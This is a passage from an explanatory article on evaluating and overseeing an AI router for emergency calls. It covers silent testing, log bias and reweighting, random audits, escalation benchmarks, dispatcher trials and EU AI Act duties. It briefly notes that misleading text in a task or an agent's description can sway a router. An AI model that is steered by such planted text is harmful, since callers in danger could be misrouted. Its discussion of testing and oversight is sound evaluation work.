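If the two columns are nearly equal, the router's confidence doesn't help find missed emergencies. The chatbots in the psychiatric triage test would have failed this check, because escalating every answer given with less than high confidence would have caught none of the emergencies they missed. Testers should plot missed emergencies separately from other errors. Mix-ups between the general and records agents are more common, so a plot of all errors could fall steeply just because the router escalates those mix-ups.

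### Changed agents, callers and wording

The pool of agents will change after the first test. If the operator adds a billing agent whose description mentions "hospital documents", for example, testers can rerun the old calls and inspect every assignment that changed, starting with the emergencies. Reid and colleagues point out that rewording an existing agent's prompt or adding a tool also effectively creates a new agent that needs testing.

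A separate test should check what the router does when an agent is unavailable. In the earlier softmax example, the router gave the records agent a 66% probability for the chest-pain call. If the emergency agent goes offline and the router recalculates, that probability rises to 73%. The router appears more confident in the wrong agent because the right one is no longer an option. It passes the test only if it escalates the call.

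To test how a router handles unfamiliar wording, testers should exclude close paraphrases of the training calls from the test. When Bala did this, a linear classifier's F1 score fell by 10 points, far more than the encoder's, so the ordinary test had overstated the simpler router's performance. Testers should also include typos and rewordings, which led many routers in RouterArena to change their choice of model. Misleading text in a task or an agent's description can also sway a router, so the test should include examples of both.

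None of the router benchmarks described earlier uses spoken calls. Testers could check the effect of accents by having several people record the same scripts and playing the recordings through the line's own speech recognition. If the router sends one speaker to the emergency agent and another to the records agent, the wording can't explain the difference. The test also needs enough emergency calls in each additional language. If the router misses none of 150 emergency calls in Spanish, the upper bound on its miss rate for Spanish-speaking callers is 2%, however many English calls it handled correctly.

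When a caller needs both a form and help with chest pain, the router should pass the test only if it selects both agents and calls the emergency agent first. Bala's tests score whether the router selects every required agent, but not the order in which it calls them.

Callers may also have different rights to information. In one of IMDA's case studies, the consultancy Knovel tested an internal AI system at a Singapore property company. Knovel used seven accounts and four areas of company data, asked indirect questions about areas an account wasn't allowed to see, and compared the answers with those given to authorized users. A similar test could check whether the router lets a caller's employer see her medical file through the records agent.

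### Running the router silently

Once the router passes these tests, it can run beside the human dispatchers, recording which agent it would have chosen without affecting any call. LiteLLM offers this kind of "shadow" evaluation for routers that choose among language models. It can compare several router settings on the same sampled requests, so differences in quality and cost don't come from one setting getting easier requests.

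When the router disagrees with a dispatcher, the router may be right. If they disagree on 400 of 10,000 calls, reviewers should examine all 400 to see which choice was right. They should also examine a random sample of the other 9,600, because the router and the dispatcher may both have mistaken an emergency for a form request.

Silent running also creates an ethical problem. The router may flag an emergency that the dispatcher has missed, and staff can hardly ignore the flag to keep the experiment clean. The operator could show a supervisor such flags immediately and record the dispatcher's original decision for the comparison.

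After that, the operator can give the router real calls in stages. IMDA suggests initially limiting the users, tools or connected systems. The emergency line could start with callers who have already chosen "medical records" from a menu, and keep a dispatcher listening. But Reid and colleagues warn that close supervision during a pilot can hide coordination failures that appear only when people step back. A good pilot therefore doesn't prove that the router works unsupervised, so the operator should reduce supervision gradually and keep measuring the router's performance.

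### What the logs leave out

When the router sends a call to the general agent, the log records how that agent did, but not how the emergency agent would have done. *Your Model Router Is a Load Balancer That Cannot See the Load* (2026), a tianpan.co blog post, contrasts this with spam filtering, where users eventually mark the messages that slipped through. Follow-up can reveal that a caller had a heart attack, whichever agent took the call, but not whether another agent would have recognized it.

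Comparing the agents' average results in the log can be badly misleading. Suppose there are 1,000 easy and 1,000 hard calls about symptoms. The emergency agent handles 95% of the easy calls and 80% of the hard ones well, while the general agent handles 90% of the easy calls and 40% of the hard ones well. The router sends 90% of the easy calls to the general agent and 90% of the hard calls to the emergency agent. In the log, the general agent then averages 85% and the emergency agent 81.5%, even though the emergency agent is better at both kinds of call.

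| Agent | Easy calls handled well | Hard calls handled well | Success rate in the log | Success rate if it took every call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency agent | 95 of 100 | 720 of 900 | 81.5% | 87.5% |
| General agent | 810 of 900 | 40 of 100 | 85.0% | 65.0% |

The general agent has the better average in the log, although it is worse on both kinds of call. A router trained on these averages would send that agent more emergencies.

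Random assignment can correct this if the router records the probability of each choice. To estimate how well another routing rule $\pi$ would have done, the operator uses only the calls on which the router happened to make the same choice as $\pi$, and gives more weight to the unlikely choices:

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\mathbf{1}[a_i=\pi(x_i)]}{p_i}\,r_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the agent that took call $x_i$, $p_i$ is the probability that the router would choose that agent, and $r_i$ is the result. Suppose the exceptions in the example were random. Each of the 95 easy calls that the emergency agent handled well had a 10% chance of going there, so it counts as 10 calls. Each of the 720 hard calls it handled well had a 90% chance, so it counts as 1.11. The total is $950 + 800 = 1{,}750$ out of 2,000, or 87.5%, which is the emergency agent's true success rate.

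The method fails if the router never tries some choices, because those choices have no results to weight. Very rare choices also make the estimate unreliable, because a call assigned with 1% probability counts as 100 calls and a few lucky results can dominate.

The main objection to random choices on an emergency line is that they affect real people. In the example, the general agent failed on 60 of the 100 hard calls it received, and the emergency agent would have failed on about 20. No estimate of the router's quality can justify about 40 avoidable failures. The operator should randomize only where both agents are good enough and a mistake does little harm, for instance by sending some requests for opening hours to the records agent.

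The router could also randomize in the safer direction by sending 1% of apparently harmless calls to the emergency agent, which would ask a few questions about symptoms. This would uncover some missed emergencies while there is still time to help, but it would delay some callers who only want a form. The operator would have to pause these random assignments whenever the emergency agent is busy.

Replay avoids the risk to callers by giving a recorded request to an agent that didn't handle it, with its tools disconnected from the real world. This works well for a request such as "Where do I send this form?", because the agent can answer from the request alone. It works less well for a caller reporting chest pain, because the recording contains the caller's answers to the first agent's questions, and another agent might ask different ones. A simulated caller can answer those, but only with facts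 that somebody recorded or made up.

### Outcomes, audits and retests

Monitoring is the least developed part of the official advice. In three workshops and a literature review on monitoring AI after deployment, NIST (2026) found repeated calls for more guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring. On the emergency line, the operator would at a minimum need to track outcomes for every route, including calls that a contractor takes over, by linking each call to later calls, hospital visits and deaths.

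Linked records will miss some harm, so reviewers should also audit a random sample of low-urgency assignments by listening to the calls and contacting the callers. Suppose a router sends 50,000 calls a year to a low-urgency route and 100 of them are emergencies. A random sample of 500 calls has about a 63% chance of including at least one of those emergencies. Raising that chance to 95% takes a sample of about 1,500.

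Reviewers can find more missed emergencies by sampling suspicious calls more heavily, as long as they correct for the uneven sampling afterwards. They might audit 10% of the 5,000 calls closest to the emergency threshold and 1% of the other 45,000. If they find six emergencies in the first group and one in the second, the estimated total is $6\times10 + 1\times100 = 160$. This estimate is very uncertain because most of it comes from a single call. That call does show that the router can miss an emergency even when the call's score is far from the threshold.

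Every change to the pool should lead to another test, though not always the full one. IMDA suggests sorting changes by risk, with a lighter review for small prompt changes and a full review for a new model. Adding new opening hours to the general agent's instructions might mean rerunning a few hundred standard calls. Changing the emergency agent's model would mean repeating the test with 3,000 emergencies, including some the developers haven't seen, since they may have tuned the router to the old ones.

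Some changes come from outside the organization. A supplier may update a model without notice, or a heatwave may change what callers report. Running a small set of fixed test calls every day could detect a model update, because the same calls would start going to different agents. It wouldn't detect a change in what callers report, so the operator also has to compare recent calls with those in the original test and add new cases when they differ.

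## Human oversight, escalation and legal duties

Tests and audits measure how often a router fails, but helping a caller whose call is going to the wrong agent takes a person who can still change the outcome. The table compares the points at which staff could act on an emergency line with 100 calls an hour, using made-up handling times.

| Where a person acts | Staff time | What this can miss |
|---|---|---|
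| Deciding in advance which agents may take which calls | A few days before launch and after each change | A danger that the router doesn't recognize |
| Approving every assignment, 30 seconds each | 50 minutes per hour | A wrong choice that looks right at a glance |
| Handling the 5% of calls that the router escalates, 6 minutes each | 30 minutes per hour | Calls on which the router is confident but wrong |
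| Reviewing 1% of calls afterwards, 15 minutes each | 15 minutes per hour | Most individual errors, and it comes too late for the caller |
| Stopping the router | Seconds, plus enough staff to take over | Rare errors that set off no alarm |

One person could approve every assignment, but calls would queue when several arrive close together. If calls arrive at random, the average call waits about 75 seconds for the reviewer and then another 30 for the check. A second reviewer would cut the wait for a reviewer to about 3 seconds.

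Keeping a reviewer attentive is harder than giving them enough time. The first version of the router in the made-up test above missed 8 emergencies in 1,000 calls, so its reviewer would see one missed emergency in about 125 assignments, or roughly every 75 minutes. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper on how AI agents should hand work to each other and to people, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn that overseers who receive too many requests start approving them by habit. They suggest letting routine tasks through and requiring a justification or manual step only when the stakes or the uncertainty are high. That helps only if the system detects the high stakes, and the chatbots in the psychiatric triage test were highly confident about every emergency they missed.

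A stop button also requires enough people to take over the work when the AI is stopped. If each call takes a dispatcher four minutes, 100 calls an hour require about seven dispatchers. They also need practice. Tomašev and colleagues point out that people who handle only the difficult cases lose the experience they need for them, and propose giving staff some routine work that the AI could have done.

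### Escalation as one of the router's actions

Escalation can be one of a router's ordinary choices. *AgentGate* (Cheng, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a router that first picks one of four actions: call one agent, plan a sequence of several, answer directly, or escalate. If the action involves agents, a second stage picks them and fills in the details they need, such as a time or place.

Each stage reports a confidence between 0 and 1, and the system uses the lower of the two:

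$$\gamma_{\text{eff}} = \min(\gamma_{\text{act}}, \gamma_{\text{str}})$$

If this falls below a threshold, a stronger model in the cloud makes the routing decision again. The separate "escalate" action means refusing or deferring a request because of safety, privacy, missing authorization or policy. Neither step necessarily involves a human.

The benchmark has 3,200 requests, of which 400 are for testing. The requests concern services such as food delivery, taxis and flight bookings, and some are deliberately confusing, for example because agents have overlapping abilities. The table shows how well different routers escalated.

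| Router | Right action | Escalations that were correct | Cases needing escalation that it caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 74.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Matching and ranking agents | 92.5% | 100% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, treating agents as ordinary tools | 24.0% | 24% | 100% |
| *AgentGate* with Qwen2.5-3B | 89.8% | 92% | 48% |
| *AgentGate* with Phi-3.5-mini | 96.3% | 100% | 80% |
| *AgentGate* with Qwen2.5-7B | 94.3% | 100% | 100% |

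Phi-3.5-mini chose the right action most often but missed a fifth of the cases that needed escalation. The smallest Qwen model was right on nearly 90% of requests but missed more than half of the cases that needed escalation. The tool-calling router caught all of these cases, but its figures match those of a router that escalates everything.

The perfect score is encouraging, but judging by the percentages, only about 100 test cases needed escalation. A router that catches all 100 could still have a true miss rate of up to 3%. The router tested here was also trained on 2,400 requests from the same benchmark, none of which was a medical emergency.

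Forcing many requests to the stronger model in the cloud didn't help in a trial on 50 requests. The share of necessary escalations caught fell from 100% to 91.7%, which is consistent with one extra miss in 12. Cheng, Cui and colleagues say the main remaining problem is deciding when to call the stronger model.

On an emergency line, a failure at either stage of *AgentGate* should send the caller to a person. Under its existing fallback rules, if the first stage fails and at least one agent is available, the system calls an agent. If the second stage then produces no valid choice, the system picks the agent whose description shares the most words with the request. For the caller who mentions a discharge form and, at the end, chest pain, that would probably be the records agent.

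### Do people choose better when a router advises them?

In their user study, Bhatt and colleagues let people decide who should answer a question. They recruited 80 people online and gave each 60 multiple-choice mathematics questions at elementary, high-school or college level. Twenty worked alone. The other 60 could hand any question to a language model or to a simulated human with the average accuracy of the first group, and then had to accept the answer. Twenty of these received no advice, and 20 received suggestions from the router. Among the last 20, anyone who got a question wrong alone also had to hand over the next question at that level.

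A further experiment let participants see an agent's answer and override it.

| Condition | Correct, bound by the agent's answer | Correct, free to override |
|---|---|---|
| Agents available, no suggestions | 58.1% | 61.6% |
| Suggestions from the router | 61.4% | 61.5% |
| Suggestions and forced handovers after a mistake | 65.2% | 66.3% |

People working alone scored 59.3%, so having helpers but no advice brought no benefit when the choice was final. When participants could override the answer, the router's suggestions made no difference. Forced handovers produced the best results in both versions.

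The gain from forced handovers probably doesn't come from the handovers alone. On high-school questions, the group that had to accept the answers scored 60.3%, although the simulated human was right about 55% of the time and the language model 44%. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that having to accept the answers made people more alert. If so, a similar rule for dispatchers might work mainly by making them more careful with the calls they keep.

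The study is weaker evidence that people are bad at choosing helpers, because its scoring discouraged handovers. Participants earned 10 points for a correct answer but lost 3 for asking the language model. The model was right on 51% of college questions, so asking it earned $0.51 \times 10 - 3 = 2.1$ points on average. Working alone earned about 4.4, and even a random guess earned 2.5. Participants who wanted points were therefore right to answer these questions themselves, even though the model was more accurate.

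The seven-point gap between no advice and forced handovers is also uncertain, because chance could explain it given the reported standard errors of about 3 points per group. But those standard errors match an average of the standard errors for the three levels, which would overstate the uncertainty of the overall scores. Participants also lost only a few points for a wrong answer, so the results are weak evidence of how dispatchers behave when a life is at stake.

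### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomized trial on real emergency calls that tested whether dispatchers act on a computer's warning. A model updated its estimate of the chance of cardiac arrest every second during a call. When the estimate crossed a threshold, the system randomly either showed the dispatcher an alert or recorded it silently. The trial ran in Copenhagen from September 2018 to the end of 2019, and the main analysis covered 654 confirmed arrests.

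Dispatchers recognized 93.1% of cardiac arrests when they could see the model's alert and 90.5% when the alert was hidden, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.15). Recognition took about 1.7 minutes on average in both groups, although the model had raised its alert about 20 seconds before dispatchers recognized the arrest.

The model detected 85.0% of the 1,110 cardiac arrests in the calls it processed, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers. In the group with visible alerts, dispatchers failed to recognize 22 arrests that the model had flagged.

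But Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a ten-percentage-point improvement. Dispatchers who were not shown the alerts missed only 9.5% of cardiac arrests, so even perfect use of the alerts could not have produced an improvement that large. The result is compatible with no effect or with a gain of several percentage points.

Dispatchers also had some reason to distrust the alerts, since fewer than one in five was correct. Blomberg and colleagues estimated that following every alert would have led dispatchers to recognize 54 more arrests, but would also have caused 1,519 unnecessary full emergency responses, about 28 for each additional arrest recognized. Dispatchers should have followed every alert if a missed arrest is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, as in the earlier threshold example, but they were right to be selective if it is only 10 times as bad. The alerts in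 the trial came without reasons, which *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* discusses.

### Dispatchers who follow the advice

*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026), a later trial in Sweden, found a different pattern. It studied 1,245 situations in which one ambulance became free while several low-priority patients were waiting. In about half of them, chosen at random, dispatchers could see which patient a model rated most at risk before they decided who got the ambulance.

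The ambulance went to the sickest patient, as judged by vital signs measured later, in 68.3% of situations with the tool and 62.5% without it. Random choice would have sent it to the sickest patient in 55.7%. The median time from comparing the patients to sending the ambulance was 96 seconds with the tool and 202 seconds without it.

Dispatchers who saw the model's choice followed it 80.9% of the time. Those who couldn't see it picked the same patient as the model 54.0% of the time, so the advice seems to have changed about a quarter of the decisions. This kind of comparison measures how much a tool influences decisions. Seattle's fire department has not published one for its own prompts.

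The interface also marked each recommendation as high or low confidence. Dispatchers followed 81.7% of the high-confidence recommendations and 80.3% of the low-confidence ones, although the model's choice was right in 78.5% of high-confidence situations and 67.4% of low-confidence ones. Following the less accurate advice almost as often is a form of over-reliance, even though the tool helped on average.

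Overruling the model didn't improve the dispatchers' results either. Spangler and colleagues calculated afterwards that following every recommendation would have raised the success rate from 68.3% to 72.2%. Dispatchers overruled the model in 19% of cases, so the gain implies that in those cases the model's choice would have been right about 20 percentage points more often than theirs. Following the model only when it was confident, and leaving the other half of the decisions to dispatchers, would have achieved 71.8%, which suggests that dispatchers could skip the confident recommendations with little loss.

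These findings are tentative. Spangler and colleagues report that the main result can gain or lose statistical significance depending on the random numbers used to fill in missing vital signs. Dispatchers knew which group each situation was in, and some may have repeated a comparison to get the advice. All the patients were low-priority, so the trial can't show whether dispatchers would follow a model that ranked a possible heart attack too low.

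Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, reviewed 18 studies published since 2021, of which only the Swedish and Danish trials were randomized. They rated the Swedish trial at high risk of bias and had some concerns about the Danish one. They recommend that dispatchers keep the final decision and that services record the AI's output, any override and the final choice. These records matter because the two trials suggest opposite remedies. The Danish dispatchers might have needed more reason to trust the alerts, while the Swedish dispatchers needed to distinguish strong recommendations from weak ones.

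### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, includes AI that classifies emergency calls, dispatches emergency services, sets dispatch priorities or triages emergency patients. The European Emergency Number Association's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* notes that the Act allows such systems but subjects them to specific rules.

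The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a web page of examples, shows that a tool can be high-risk even if a human makes the decision. Its high-risk examples include software that listens for signs of a life-threatening emergency and advises the call-taker, which closely resembles the Copenhagen tool. This entry doesn't cover software that only transcribes calls and picks out keywords, because that software doesn't classify the calls.

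Routing alone doesn't make a system high-risk. In its examples on public benefits, the Commission doesn't classify software as high-risk if it only recommends which office should assess an application. A router for emergency calls is different because its choice affects how urgently somebody gets help.

The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed and markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. These are the most relevant ones for a router:

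- **Logging (Articles 12, 19 and 26).** The system must be able to record events automatically, and both provider and deployer must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The Act doesn't prescribe a format for routers, but a useful log would contain the caller's words, the available agents, their scores, the choice and any override.
- **Human oversight (Article 14).** The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.
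- **Use (Article 26).** The deployer must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. It must also monitor the system, and suspend use and report if a serious risk appears. When an Annex III system makes or assists decisions about people, the deployer has to tell them, as Seattle did not tell its 911 callers.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union postponed them shortly before that date through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for Annex III systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, AI built into regulated products has until August 2, 2028, and a grace period covers some systems already on the market. An agent that assesses symptoms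 may count as a medical device and follow the later date, so the router and the emergency agent on the same line could have different deadlines.

People often summarize the EU AI Act as requiring a human to make every high-risk decision. Bhatt and colleagues do this when they describe their mask, which reserves high-risk tasks for humans, as a simplified way to comply. They cite amendments that the European Parliament adopted in 2023, before the Act was final.

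The final Act requires effective oversight in proportion to the system's risk, autonomy and context, but it doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, where two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An operator could therefore let a router assign emergency calls automatically if trained staff can monitor it and intervene in time. The operator would also have to check EU data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person.

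Putting a human in charge of each decision is also not enough by itself to satisfy the Act. A reviewer with a few seconds per call, no access to the caller's words and no authority to stop the system would approve every assignment while providing little oversight.

### The position in the United States

The United States has no federal law equivalent to Annex III, so a city can add AI to its 911 line without meeting national logging, oversight and disclosure duties designed for that use. A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires testing, monitoring and human oversight for high-impact AI, but it binds federal agencies, while cities and counties run most 911 centers.

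Other laws still apply. The Food and Drug Administration can regulate medical software as a device, depending on its function. Disability and civil rights laws forbid public services from discriminating, which could matter if a router works worse for callers with speech impairments. State and local rules, such as Seattle's surveillance ordinance, add duties. After an injury, a court may have to decide whether the 911 service was negligent, though many states limit the liability of these services.

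Once the EU's duties apply, an operator will need logs and trained overseers before anything goes wrong. An American operator may not learn what its duties were until a lawsuit, and by then the records that could explain the assignment may not exist.

### Who answers for a wrong assignment

In many systems, one company will own the router, others the agents, and a public body the service. Suppose the router sends the caller with chest pain to the records agent and the caller dies. The router's supplier may have trained it badly, or the agent's supplier may have described the agent as suitable for all "patient requests". The service may also have set too high a penalty for using the emergency agent's time, in which case the router worked as configured.

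Tomašev and colleagues propose that responsibility should follow the chain of contracts. If A delegates to B and B delegates to C, A holds B liable for C's failure, and B seeks compensation from C. On the emergency line, the service would claim against the router's supplier, which could then claim against the supplier of the records agent.

When a task passes through a long chain of agents, nobody may be answerable for the result. One proposal is to add "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the responsible human for new authority. Stopping is reasonable before an agent transfers money, but a caller with chest pain can't wait for someone to renew a router's authority. In emergencies, the system would need a safe default, such as connecting the caller to a dispatcher while the human decides.

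*Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026) instead offers a formal way to divide responsibility for an error among the agents in a chain. In the example, it might assign 60% to the router, 30% to the records agent for not handing the call back, and 10% to whoever set the costs. The paper presents its method as an extension of the DeepMind proposal, but the two would suit different purposes. The shares would help in deciding what to repair, while each company could use the chain of contracts to identify whom to pursue.

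Dividing the blame requires knowing what caused the failure, but the failure-tracing studies described earlier suggest that the cause is often unclear. If the cause is misidentified, a formula for dividing the blame can't correct the error. It would also be unfair to make a bereaved family wait until three companies had agreed on their shares.

Contracts also leave a gap, which general liability law has to fill, because the caller has no contract with any of the companies. In the EU, the revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, for products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies then divide the cost among themselves. The family would still have to prove that a product was defective, although courts can order companies to disclose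 evidence and in some cases presume a defect.

The AI Act also limits how far suppliers can pass responsibility to one another. Under Article 25, a company that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one by changing its intended purpose takes on the provider's duties. An emergency service that adapts an ordinary office router to sort 112 calls could become a provider even if it built no AI itself. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* describes draft guidance under which the original supplier of an agentic platform has high-risk duties unless its documentation, marketing and contracts consistently exclude high-risk uses.

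None of these rules should make the dispatcher the default person to blame. Tomašev and colleagues use Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a situation where a person has little control over an automated system but is held liable when it fails. A dispatcher who had five seconds to approve the records agent, and saw only the words "medical form request", would be in that position. Before anyone holds the dispatcher responsible, the log should show what was on the screen, how long the dispatcher had, and whether they could have chosen another agent.
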